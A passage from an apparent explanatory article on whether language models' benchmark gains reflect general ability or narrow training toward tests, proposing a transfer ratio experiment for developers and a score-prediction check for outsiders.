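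Even if those habits don't transfer, developers could still cover most of the work customers care about. Epoch AI thinks this could continue as long as developers can pay for the data and computing power. But if the contingent view is right, they would have to pay for every improvement separately, and models would stay weak at anything the training left out.

History gives the objection some support. Moritz Hardt argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks helped the field even though researchers competed for years on public test sets that, according to statistical theory, should have been locked away. The old image benchmarks are a limited guide, though, because they measured much narrower skills than developers now claim for language models.

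Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual, has not leaked, and was not a training target. If scores on it still follow the general index, that supports the deep view. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it trained on.

Developers do know, so they could run a cleaner experiment. They could train a model on some kinds of task, keep other kinds out of training entirely, and compare the gains:

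transfer = gain on untrained kinds of task / gain on trained kinds of task

If scores rise by 20 points on the kinds of task used in training and by 15 on other kinds, measured on comparable scales, transfer (the ratio of the second gain to the first) is 0.75 and the training has mostly built general ability. If scores on the other kinds rise by only 2 points, transfer is 0.1 and the training has mostly built the skills it targeted. The other kinds must be left out of training entirely, because holding back only a few questions of each kind would still let the model practise that kind of task.

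Outsiders could run a rougher version with a new test. They would estimate its difficulty from older models' scores, predict the newest models' scores from the general index, and subtract the predictions from the actual results, much as Taori and colleagues did for image classifiers. If new models repeatedly scored below the predictions on unfamiliar tests, that would support the claim that training toward benchmarks inflates the tested abilities. A few scores far above the predictions would point to skills that other tests had missed.

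Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly get more attention. If so, a collection of well-known new tests would make those models look overrated even if they weren't. To avoid this bias, the designers of a new test would have to commit to publishing it before seeing any scores.
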